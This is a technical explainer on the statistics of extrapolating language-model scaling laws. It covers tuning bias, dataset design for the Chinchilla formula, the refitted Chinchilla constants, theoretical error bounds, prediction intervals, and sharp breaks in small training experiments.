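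Researchers have proposed reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the error of any fit in each box. It discards boxes whose bound is too high and splits the others until it can put guaranteed limits on the predictions. The range is a big improvement on a single curve, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value. Its width depends on the tolerance that the researcher chooses, and the guarantee applies only if the formula holds.

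### Poorly tuned small models

So far the errors in the runs have been random, but tuning causes errors in one direction, because a run with badly chosen settings ends with a higher loss than the model could have reached. In the tuning experiment by Lourie and colleagues, 4 configurations per size showed no scaling law, 16 were too few for a reliable estimate, 64 made the law visible but imprecise, and 256 gave an accurate law.

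Small models need the most attempts because fewer configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly drawn configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random attempts would include at least one such configuration about 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger.

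The weights in the five-run example show why this is harmful. If weak tuning raises the loss of the small models more than that of the large ones, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast loss for a large run is too low. A bootstrap won't reveal the problem, because every resample draws on the same badly tuned runs.

Lourie and colleagues also estimate how much tuning is enough. With M random configurations, the expected gap between the best one and the true optimum shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). The effective number of settings, γ, is the number of independent directions in which changes near the optimum affect the loss. Reaching the same expected gap takes about 14 configurations when γ = 1, 100 when γ = 2, and about 860 when γ = 3. In their experiments, γ fell to 1 as models grew. These numbers are a rough guide because the derivation leaves out variation between seeds.

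Among the other choices in the method, how to count parameters made little difference. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the 268-million-parameter test models, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced it by 98 per cent.

### Runs at one ratio of data to parameters

Many teams train all their small models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20 to 1. This is sensible for training, but it produces poor data for fitting the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, because the formula has separate terms for parameters N and tokens D.

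Suppose that both exponents are 0.25 and that every run uses 16 tokens per parameter. Then D = 16N, and since 16^(−0.25) is 0.5, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + 0.5B) / N^0.25

Runs at 16 tokens per parameter can determine only the sum A + 0.5B. This sum is 600 both when A = 400 and B = 400 and when A = 500 and B = 200, so the two versions agree on every run at this ratio, whatever the model's size, and more such runs would not show which is right. At 256 tokens per parameter the sum is A + 0.25B, which is 500 for the first version and 550 for the second, a 10 per cent difference in excess loss.

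Real exponents are often close but rarely identical. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that when all runs share the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number for A and B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The condition number measures how unevenly the runs constrain different combinations of A and B, and halving a small gap roughly quadruples it.

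To test the practical effect, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. A narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and a grid combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. They fitted four formulas to runs from each design on five text collections. Formulas fitted to the grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. Many of those comparisons reuse the same training runs and differ only in where the fitting optimizer started. A fairer count uses the 50 combinations of formula, text and training stage, and the grid had the lower average error in 49 of them. Formulas fitted to the narrow design matched their own runs more closely than those fitted to the grid.

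The choice of design can also change the model size that a developer would choose based on the fit. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the grid implied 0.68. With 100 times as much compute, the best model would be about 5 times as large under the first estimate and about 23 times as large under the second. The grid's exponent isn't trustworthy either, because the floor in that fit had fallen to zero, the lowest value the software allowed.

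The argument against a single ratio is mathematical and does not depend on these experiments, but the advantage of a grid over several ratios is less certain. In a smaller test at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won only 19 of 30 comparisons. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs, the more varied subsets won just half the time.

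### The Chinchilla constants

The best-known constants in this field were wrong for several years. In the 2022 study that popularized the Chinchilla formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways. Two of them supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the formula, implied about 70.

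In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. They excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
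| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53. At Chinchilla's scale of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. At a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the predictions are 1.79 and 1.88. As in the invented example, fits with different floors agree in one region and diverge beyond it.

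This happened because the original team mistakenly averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made the optimizer stop before it reached the best constants. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version. The confirmation matters because the new fit relies on losses read from a colour scale, which are accurate only to about 0.01.

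The same fault made the error ranges far too narrow. During the bootstrap the optimizer barely moved from its starting point, so every resample gave nearly the same answer. The original study gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80 per cent range about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so getting a range as narrow as the original would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or roughly 600,000.

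Rounding added a separate error. The original paper printed β as 0.28, although the unrounded value was 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by about 13 per cent. With all five constants rounded as printed, the predicted loss for the 1-billion-parameter model is 2.58 instead of 2.53, a 2 per cent error in the middle of the data.

The recommended ratio was much more stable than the constants. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, yet the best ratio was still only 25.6 tokens per parameter. B can change this much because β changes with it and largely cancels the effect near the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original results under various perturbations and also found the compute-optimal advice robust. But the uncertainty grows with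 scale. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the new fit is consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### What better experiments can repair

Some of these errors can be reduced by choosing different runs, and adding small runs often takes the least compute. In the five-run example with an unknown floor, the estimated floor has a standard error of 0.043. Adding two smaller runs, at 10^17 and 10^17.5 operations, lowers it to 0.023 and uses only 0.3 per cent more compute. Adding one run at 10^21 lowers it to 0.012 but takes about seven times as much compute as the original five runs together. The small runs help this much only if the formula still holds at their scale and their results have the same 2 per cent scatter, and small models need the most tuning.

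Lourie and colleagues work out how to divide a tuning budget to account for this. Their example has four model sizes, each needing four times as much compute per run as the one before, and the target lies one step beyond the largest. The smallest size should get the most runs and the largest size the most compute. The largest gets about a fifth fewer runs than the next size down but about three times the compute. They have not yet tested the plan in an experiment. The plan also treats the curve as a straight line, so it gives almost no runs to the second size, which has a weight of zero. That would be a mistake if the floor were unknown, since in the five-run example an error in the middle run moves the fitted floor about as much as an equal percentage error in the excess at either end.

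Spacing the ratios of tokens to parameters widely does more to separate the effects of data and model size than using many ratios. Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing the runs equally between two ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with a range of model sizes at each. They also give a test that researchers can apply to a design before training anything, which 11 of 24 published designs passed. The original Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so their design did not cause the faulty constants.

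If the budget allows only one ratio, Kricheli and colleagues recommend fitting the combined coefficient and not reporting A and B separately. That coefficient is enough to predict a larger model at the same ratio, but not to decide whether a different ratio would be better. Similarly, when the floor is uncertain, a developer choosing between two designs can compare them at scales just above the data, where the curves are still reliable, and train a larger pair if the result is too close to call.

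## When extrapolation error can be bounded

The standard errors in the previous section are valid only if the formula holds. Without a formula, completed runs place almost no limit on the result of a larger run. Any bound on the error must come from an assumption about the curve, and a stronger assumption gives a tighter bound.

### Two curves that agree on every run

Take the earlier curve y = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30) with runs at x = 1, 10 and 100, and let u be the base-10 logarithm of x, so that the runs lie at u = 0, 1 and 2. Now add a term that is zero at all three:

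y = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30) + k·u(u − 1)(u − 2)

This curve gives the same three losses as the original for every value of k. At x = 1,000, the original curve predicts 2.13. The extra term equals 6k there, so the new curve predicts 2.73 if k = 0.1 and 1.53 if k = −0.1. With the right k, the new curve can predict any value at that point. More runs don't solve the problem, because the extra term can have one factor for each run that makes the term zero there.

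This term also shifts the curve slightly between the runs, where a further run might reveal it. An extra term that is zero up to u = 2 and K·exp(−1/(u − 2)) beyond it avoids this. The two curves then agree at every scale up to x = 100, including untested ones, but differ by 0.37K at x = 1,000. The new curve has derivatives of every order, even at the join, so smoothness in the ordinary sense gives no bound either.

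The only remaining bounds come from the measure itself. An error rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

None of this makes the strange curves likely. But rejecting them requires a reason from outside the runs, as it did for the parabola that fitted the same three losses.

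### Assumptions about shape

If more scale never makes the result worse, the loss of 2.25 at x = 100 is an upper limit for every larger run, although the lower limit is still zero. This assumption, called monotonicity, is safest when it follows from how the result is defined. For example, the lowest loss achievable within a compute budget can't rise as the budget grows, because a developer can leave part of the budget unused. Similarly, *Practical Scaling Laws* counts the lowest loss a model reaches at any point in training, so longer training can't raise it. Larger models can still raise it when the amount of unique data is fixed. In that study's tests on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best model size was about 250,000 parameters.

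A lower limit follows from diminishing returns, the assumption that each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by no more than the one before. A curve of this kind can't drop below the straight line through its last two runs, drawn against the logarithm of scale. The losses at x = 10 and x = 100 then give these limits:

| Scale x | Lower limit | Loss on the invented curve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
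| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 2.02 | 2.25 |

These limits hold for every curve of this shape, whatever its formula. But many real curves have a different shape. Shifted power laws and many test scores start flat and then steepen when plotted against the logarithm of scale.

If there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, extrapolation error can be bounded even when the curve may bend in either direction. Suppose the slope of the excess loss on logarithmic axes, which is the exponent at that scale, changes by at most q for each tenfold increase in scale. Then, d tenfold increases beyond the data, the curve can differ from a straight-line continuation by at most a factor of 10^(qd²/2). The distance is squared because changes in slope accumulate. With q = 0.05, the largest possible difference is 6 per cent after one order of magnitude,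 26 per cent after two and a factor of 2.5 after four. This bound excludes errors in the estimated floor and final slope.

Choosing q, the limit on how fast the exponent can change, is difficult. In a BNSL curve, the exponent changes fastest at a break, by about 0.58c/f per tenfold increase in scale, where c is the total change in the exponent and f is the width of the break. For c = 0.5, this rate is 0.29 for a gentle break with f = 1 and 2.9 for a sharp one with f = 0.1. Setting q to 0.05 rules out both breaks. Raising q to 0.29 allows the gentle break, but the error bound grows to 39 per cent after one order of magnitude and a factor of 3.8 after two. Raising q enough to allow the sharp break increases the bound to a factor of more than 25 after one order of magnitude.

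### Analytic curves

Mathematicians have studied another assumption in more detail, which is that the function is analytic. This means that a power series reproduces it exactly around each point. Two different analytic functions can't agree over a whole interval, so this assumption rules out the second construction above, and perfect measurements across an interval would determine the entire curve. Real measurements contain noise, so the extrapolation error depends on how fast the effect of that noise grows outside the interval.

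Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, worked out the rate. Rescale the horizontal axis so that the data run from −1 to 1, and call the position on it t. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The curve is analytic inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, whose two half-axes add up to ρ.
- Its absolute value inside that ellipse never exceeds Q.
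- The samples are equally spaced from −1 to 1.
- Every sample is within ε of the true value.

The theorem applies from the edge of the data to the tip of the ellipse, at t = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. It uses two quantities:

r(t) = [t + √(t² − 1)] / ρ  and  α(t) = −log r(t) / log ρ

If there are enough samples, the error at t is at most

C × Q/(1 − r) × (ε/Q)^α

where C depends on ρ and, weakly, on ε. At the edge of the data α is 1, so the error is proportional to the noise. It falls to 0 at the tip, where the noise level no longer matters and there is no bound.

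The prediction comes from a polynomial fitted by least squares, and the bound comes from choosing its degree M to balance two errors. The omitted terms can contribute up to about Qr^M at t, which shrinks as M grows. The noise contributes about ε(ρr)^M, which grows with M. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, and each is then Q(ε/Q)^α.

Suppose the data span four orders of magnitude in scale, the noise is 0.1 per cent of Q, and ρ = 3. One unit of t is then two orders of magnitude, so the tip of the ellipse lies 1.33 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

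| Distance beyond the data | r | α | (ε/Q)^α | Multiplied by 1/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 orders of magnitude | 0.62 | 0.43 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.87 | 0.12 | 42% | 334% |

The percentages are fractions of Q, before multiplication by C. Extrapolation amplifies the noise about 50 times at 0.4 orders and about 425 times at one order. The bound at one order is useless, because the curve never exceeds Q inside the ellipse, so even a prediction of zero would be off by at most Q.

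The 5 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks. If the invented loss curve has runs from x = 1 to x = 10,000, the ellipse extends 1.33 orders of magnitude below the smallest run, where the formula gives a loss of 4.5. Q must therefore be at least 4.5, and 5 per cent of Q at least about 0.23, which is more than three times the excess loss remaining at x = 10,000. Assuming monotonicity and diminishing returns is much more useful for curves that really have that shape. Applied to the last two whole orders of magnitude with the same noise, these simpler assumptions confine the loss at the same distance to a range about 0.04 wide.

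The theorem also requires far more runs than most scaling studies have. With N + 1 samples, the condition is log(Q/ε)/log ρ < ½√N. In this example, that means 160 runs, each with about 6 per cent more compute than the last. With fewer runs, the term (ε/Q)^α becomes r^(½√N). For 17 runs a quarter of an order of magnitude apart, the bound at 0.4 orders is already about equal to Q.

Better measurements help less the further we extrapolate. Reducing the noise tenfold lowers the 5 per cent to 1.8 per cent, but the 42 per cent only to 32 per cent. Once the sampling condition holds, extra runs don't improve a bound that allows for the worst possible errors. Demanet and Townsend point out that independent random errors average out, so their effect shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Errors from poor tuning all go in the same direction, so they would not average out.

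No method can avoid this loss of accuracy for every curve the theorem allows. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero over the range of the data and then grows at the same rate as their bound. If the noise can be as large as ε, the same data can fit both a curve and that curve plus this function, so any method must extrapolate badly for at least one of them.

The value of ρ matters more than the noise, and it limits how sharp a nearby break can be. In the BNSL formula, the bracket for a break becomes zero at two complex points, where the curve is generally not analytic. These points lie at the scale of the break, 1.36f orders of magnitude above and below the real axis. A sharp break has a small f, so its points are close to the axis. With ρ = 3, the ellipse contains these points for any break one order of magnitude beyond the data with f below about 0.85, which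 means a break that takes place over less than about a 42-fold range of scale. Using the theorem with that ρ therefore assumes that there is no such break.

A power law with a floor is analytic everywhere as a function of the logarithm of scale, because it is a constant plus an exponential. *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions* (Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) studies functions that are analytic everywhere and grow no faster than exp(τ|z|), where |z| is the distance from the origin and τ is a known constant. The paper assumes that the signal fades gradually towards the edges of the measured range. The furthest distance at which the function can be recovered grows roughly as log(1/ε)/τ, where ε is the noise level, so reducing the noise from one part in a thousand to one part in a million only doubles that distance. The samples give essentially no information about the function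 beyond it, in a region the paper calls "forbidden".

A researcher might assume a limit on how sharp breaks can be, but not on where they occur. The curve is then analytic in a strip around the real axis that never narrows to zero width. Batenkov and colleagues describe Trefethen's result that, for a strip extending infinitely in one direction, the number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance from the data.

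### A bound on the floor

Some assumptions limit where a curve ends up rather than its value at a particular scale. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, derives an upper limit on the floor from an axiom called complete monotonicity. It extends diminishing returns to every order: as the logarithm of the resource grows, the error falls, the rate of fall shrinks, the rate of that shrinking shrinks, and so on. If y is the error at any point on the curve, then

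floor ≤ y / (1 + N_eff), with N_eff = s²/κ

Here s is the rate at which log error falls as log resource grows, and κ is the rate at which s falls. A curve that is still steep and barely flattening has a large N_eff, so its floor must be well below the current error.

Three runs equally spaced in the logarithm of the resource are enough to estimate N_eff. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the natural logarithms of their errors, the estimate is (ℓ₃ − ℓ₁)² / [4(ℓ₁ − 2ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)]. For the losses 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25, N_eff is 0.27 and the upper limit on the floor is 2.50/1.27 = 1.97. The true floor is 2.00, so the estimated limit is wrong even with almost perfect data. The exact slopes at the middle run would give 2.00, but the formula approximates them with differences between runs whose resources differ by a factor of ten.

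Ignatov tested the bound on 117 published frontiers, which are curves of the best error achieved at each level of a resource such as training compute, parameter count or response time. The estimates appeared to violate the bound on 89 of them. The same procedure found an average of 100.3 violations in simulations of 117 frontiers that satisfied the bound by construction. The count therefore reflects the estimation procedure, and Ignatov concedes that on these data the bound "is not empirically discriminating".

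The published results cannot test the bound, even with more precise measurements, because they lie too close to their fitted floors, typically within about 5 per cent. A test would need results further above the floor. The most common formula, a power law with a floor, also equals the bound at every point, so testing the bound amounts to testing that formula.

Ignatov also warns that a high fitted floor may come from a slowly bending curve that has no floor. When he fitted the usual formula to simulated frontiers whose true floor was zero, the fitted floor accounted for 1 to 98 per cent of the error, depending on the shape of the curve. The median share for the published frontiers was 96 per cent.

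The axiom is much better justified when the resource is the number of attempts a model makes at each question. If a model fails a given question with probability g on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability g^k, and the overall error is the average of g^k over the questions. Ignatov shows that such error curves always satisfy the axiom as a function of k.

For example, a model might fail a third of the questions on a test 20 per cent of the time, another third 60 per cent of the time and the rest always. The error is 60 per cent after one attempt and 46.7 per cent after two. Those two numbers are enough to bound the error after three attempts. It can't be below 0.467²/0.600, or 36.3 per cent. The improvement from the third attempt must also be at least the square of the improvement from the second, divided by the improvement from the first, which gives an upper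 bound of 42.2 per cent. The actual error is 40.8 per cent. After ten attempts the bounds are 6 and 40 per cent, and the actual error is 33.5 per cent.

These limits can be derived without fitting a formula, but only if the attempts are independent and correct answers can be recognised reliably. No similar argument applies to training compute, because a larger training run is not a repetition of a smaller one.

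### Intervals from past errors

Most forecasters would accept a prediction interval, which may fail at a stated rate, instead of a guaranteed bound. The bootstrap intervals described earlier are too narrow to serve as prediction intervals, and adding runs makes them narrower still. In the five-run example with a known floor, the standard error at 10^21 operations was 2.7 per cent. With a hundred times as many runs at the same scales, it would be 0.27 per cent. A new run would still scatter by 2 per cent around the curve, so a bootstrap interval would be about seven times too narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* notes that it would also leave out any constant offset caused by the wrong formula.

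The same paper recommends conformal prediction, which builds the interval from the errors of earlier predictions. The procedure imitates extrapolation inside the existing data:

1. Sort the runs by the quantity to be extrapolated, such as compute.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40 per cent and predict all the runs above.
3. Record the logarithm of each prediction minus the logarithm of the actual loss.
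4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85 per cent.
5. Use the sorted errors to set the interval around the new prediction.

Suppose this produces 99 errors. A 90 per cent interval uses the 5th and 95th smallest, say −0.01 and 0.03. If the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for the new run, the interval runs from 2.00 × e^(−0.03) to 2.00 × e^(0.01), or 1.94 to 2.02. It extends further down than up because past predictions were more often too high.

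The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new error and the past errors is equally probable. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it falls between the two chosen errors 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the formula is wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way on the new run as on the old ones.

Extrapolation can violate this assumption in three ways. The procedure predicts the same large runs from several cuts, so the 99 errors are not independent. The target may also lie further from the fitted data than any run used for calibration. The most serious problem is that the target may lie in a new regime, a range of scale where the curve behaves differently. The two BNSL curves discussed earlier nearly coincide up to x = 1,000 but differ by a factor of ten at x = 1,000,000. Runs up to x = 1,000 would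 give both curves the same past errors and the same conformal interval. That interval can contain the actual result for both curves only if its upper end is at least ten times its lower end.

*Practical Scaling Laws* applies the method to several datasets. The intervals are wider on a collection of simple stories than on the Chinchilla runs, as they should be, because losses on the stories were hard to predict with any of the formulas. The paper also draws 90 per cent intervals for seven large models trained with 1.7 to 5.4 times the largest compute in the fit. Seven runs are too few to check whether such intervals contain the result 90 per cent of the time. If the runs were independent, intervals that were right only 80 per cent of the time would still contain all seven results about a fifth of the time.

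### Priors that include breaks

A Bayesian forecaster can explicitly allow for a new regime. The forecaster starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every curve under consideration, including curves with breaks of various sizes, positions and widths. The forecaster then multiplies each curve's probability by the probability of the observed results if that curve were true, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The forecast is the average of the curves' predictions, weighted by these new probabilities.

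The runs quickly reduce the probability of curves with large breaks within the range of the data. A sharp break well beyond that range has almost no effect on results within it, so the runs hardly change its probability, and the forecast depends directly on the prior.

Suppose that the excess loss follows a known power law up to the largest run and that the target is two orders of magnitude beyond it. The prior allows at most one sharp break in between. The break, if there is one, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, and equally likely to raise or lower the exponent by 0.2. The table shows the factors by which the intervals extend above and below the no-break prediction, assuming no other errors.

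| Prior probability of a break | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 30% | 1.36 | 2.15 |

If the chance of a break is 15 per cent, the 80 per cent interval is as narrow as it would be if breaks were impossible, because the forecaster can leave out every curve with a break and still be right 85 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval has to include most of the curves with a break. If the chance is 30 per cent, the 80 per cent interval is wider too. Two forecasters with the same runs and formula could therefore publish very different intervals because they assumed different chances of a break, and no one could tell from the runs whose was right.

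An 80 per cent interval can look reliable for a long time even if it does not account for breaks. If 15 per cent of curves break and the interval misses all of them but contains 92 per cent of the other results, it contains 78 per cent of results overall, close to the stated 80. A forecaster worried about breaks should ask for the 95 or 99 per cent interval, or for the stated probability of a break.

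### Measured coverage

The coverage of an interval is the share of actual results that fall inside it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* measures coverage for NeuNeu, a neural network that predicts a model's test accuracy during training. NeuNeu was trained on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts five percentiles of a later accuracy from the accuracies seen so far and the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens.

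Those percentiles are meaningful because of how training penalizes errors. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the network's prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point it is too high. The total penalty is lowest when one result in ten lies above the prediction.

The interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80 per cent of results. On runs left out of training, it contained 77.6 per cent for NeuNeu and 74.6 per cent for a version without the token probabilities.

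These figures are encouraging, partly because the test included unfamiliar models. Some had up to 12 billion parameters, and one combined the usual transformer design with recurrent layers, which process text step by step. But the network was given the first 20 per cent of each run and predicted the rest, so it extrapolated across at most a factor of five in training compute. A developer who wants to predict how a larger model will perform before training it has no such early results. The coverage figures are also averages, so coverage could be much lower on the tasks whose accuracy changed abruptly.

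Benchmark scores across many different models need another kind of interval. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* assigns each family of models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, a set of hidden abilities. A model's own abilities equal those of its family plus an amount that depends on its size and training data. Its expected score on a benchmark is then

μ = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−η))

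where γ is the score from guessing and η combines the model's abilities with the benchmark's difficulty. The actual score varies around μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is a constant estimated for each benchmark.

Suppose each question on a test has four answer choices, so γ = 0.25, and that η = 0 and φ = 50. The expected score is 62.5 per cent and the standard deviation is 6.8 percentage points. An 80 per cent interval would extend almost 9 points either way even if the researcher knew every constant exactly.

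To predict a model from a new family, the framework assumes that the family's hidden abilities are drawn at random from the same normal distribution as those of past families. This assumption plays the same role as exchangeability in conformal prediction. The paper describes its families as a working grouping and not a random sample of all possible families, so its theory measures uncertainty only under the fitted model. The formula for μ is also a single smooth S-shaped curve in η, so the interval does not account for a family whose scores depart from that curve at a larger size.

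### Whether the data can support the assumption

Completed runs can refute some assumptions about the range they cover. A clear rise in loss between two well-measured runs refutes monotonicity, and a bend that is too fast refutes a limit on the slope. No finite set of results can refute analyticity alone, because some polynomial passes through all of them and every polynomial is analytic. Runs can only refute particular values of ρ and Q, when no curve within those limits comes close enough to the results.

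Passing such a test is much weaker evidence, because the assumption has to hold at scales where nobody has measured the curve. If the runs were the only possible support for the assumption, every bound in this section would depend on a guess, except those that follow from the definition of the result or from an argument like the one about repeated attempts.

A forecaster can draw on evidence from more than a single curve. Researchers have extrapolated many past curves and then trained the larger models, and the share of those curves that broke is evidence about whether the next one will. If 50 independent curves had each continued over another factor of ten in scale without a break, a forecaster could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such breaks happen less than about 6 per cent of the time, and could reasonably base a prior on that estimate.

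*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* provides some evidence that such experience carries over. NeuNeu had a lower average error than LC-PFN, a transformer that makes Bayesian predictions using a prior learned from artificial curves, on all ten tasks and task groups the paper reports. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, NeuNeu's error was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for LC-PFN. The version of NeuNeu without token probabilities also beat LC-PFN on all ten, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole difference. Experience with real language models seems to have produced a better prior than general assumptions about learning curves. The logistic and BNSL formulas carried over less well, with errors about four times as large on the unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones.

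How well a track record of past extrapolations can bound future error depends on the cases in it. The 72 vision tasks used to test BNSL share a handful of image models and datasets, so they provide far fewer than 72 independent curves. If researchers are more likely to publish extrapolations that succeeded, the published record will make breaks look rarer than they are.

Error is harder to bound for the largest training run yet attempted, because no past curve has reached that scale. The record of past extrapolations helps only if breaks are no more common there than at smaller scales. The risk of a break also grows with the distance extrapolated. If the chance is 6 per cent for each factor of ten, it is about 17 per cent over a factor of a thousand. Fifty tests over a single factor of ten can't show whether the chance stays the same over the next two.

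## Inflection points and sharp breaks beyond the data

The bounds in the previous section either exclude sharp breaks or allow for them and become too wide to use. Sharp breaks do occur in training experiments, and two of these experiments show how close to a break the fitted runs must come before a formula can predict what happens past it.

### Three kinds of change

At an inflection point, a curve on ordinary axes changes from bending one way to bending the other. The S-curve y = 1,000/(1 + 2^(10−t)) has one at t = 10, where y is 500. Growth speeds up before that point and slows down after it.

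A break, where one power law changes to another, does not always produce an inflection point. For example, a curve that falls as x^(−0.4) up to x = 1,000 and as x^(−0.1) after that has a break at 1,000, but on linear axes it gets steadily flatter and so has no inflection point.

A discontinuity is a true jump in value. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60 per cent and a model's score rises steadily with scale. The score is continuous, but the result jumps from fail to pass at the scale where the score reaches 60 per cent.

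A single break, however sharp, changes the slope of a curve but does not make its value jump. Two breaks close together can look like a jump. If y falls as x^(−7.3) between x = 1,000 and x = 1,100 and stays flat on either side, it halves over a 10 per cent increase in scale, and someone with runs only at 900 and 1,200 could not tell this from a discontinuity. Writers often use "discontinuous" loosely. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes "discontinuous phase transitions" in training, but the curves show a long plateau followed by a rapid but continuous fall in error.

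Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as "emergent" or a "phase transition", so these behaviours are very common under their definition. In the extreme cases, the slope changes greatly over a narrow break.

### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues' main example of an extreme case is a small transformer, with a single block of layers, that learns to add four-digit numbers. They measure scale by the number of training examples, which ranges from 144 to 1,008. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could run more than 1,000 seeds at every dataset size and fit their formula, BNSL, to the averages. The averaged curve has an inflection point, and at about 415 examples it breaks to a much steeper power law.

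BNSL predicted the larger runs accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the dataset size at the break. The largest dataset had 1,008 examples, so these predictions reached at most 1.4 times the largest size used in the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted data had to extend further past the break than the predictions extended past the fitted data.

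To separate the effect of noise, they repeated the exercise with noise-free values calculated from the fitted BNSL in place of the training results. The fit then needed points only up to about 415 examples instead of 720, but the data still had to reach the break.

Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions:

1. When a curve has sharp enough breaks, the largest fitted run must reach a certain scale before anyone can extrapolate the curve perfectly, even with infinitely many seeds.
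2. When another sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no method currently exists for extrapolating past it.
3. When a sharp enough break lies far enough below the largest run, the runs from before the break often do nothing to improve the extrapolation.

They give no thresholds for "enough", and the numbers come from one task and one small model. They also describe exceptions to the claim that runs from before a break are often useless. In some of their examples, the extrapolation is accurate even though only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. One point can't determine a slope, so the fit must have drawn on the earlier points.

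### Sparse parity

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues repeat the exercise with several inputs on a task that Barak and colleagues had studied. Each example is a list of 40 random values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at four hidden positions. There are 91,390 possible sets of four positions. A guess with three positions right and one wrong does no better than chance, so a learner gets no signal from being nearly right.

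Twenty examples usually contain enough information to identify the right set, since each one rules out about half of the wrong sets. The difficulty is the computation needed to find it. For a broad class of algorithms that learn from noisy averages, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n^k (2.56 million here), where n is the length of the list and k is the number of hidden positions.

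Caballero and colleagues trained a simple network on 80,000 fresh examples per step and averaged the results over more than 100 seeds. For the first few hundred steps, neither loss nor error visibly improved. Their multi-input formula, UNSL, still extrapolated the results accurately. In another test on the same task, it extrapolated accurately to ten times the fitted scale in more than one input at once. When they fixed the width of the break at f = 1, both the fit and the extrapolation became poor in part of the range.

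They then used noiseless simulated data, as they had for addition. UNSL could extrapolate past a break only if the region spanned by the fitted runs came close enough to it. With two inputs, a break is a line on the chart of possible runs, so there may be several ways to get near it. If the break occurs where x₁ times x₂ equals 1,000,000, a run with both inputs at 1,000 and a run with x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 10,000 both reach it. A developer who can't afford a larger model might reach the same break by training a small one for longer. This would not work for a break that depends on model size alone.

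Barak and colleagues explain why the plateau ends. Throughout it, training gradually strengthens the network's response to the hidden positions without noticeably changing loss or error. One simplified network in their study multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs, so steady growth in the sums produces a sudden change in the network's output. With k = 4, when each sum has reached 10 per cent of its final strength, the product is at 0.01 per cent of its final value. It is at 6 per cent when each sum reaches 50 per cent, and at 66 per cent when each reaches 90 per cent.

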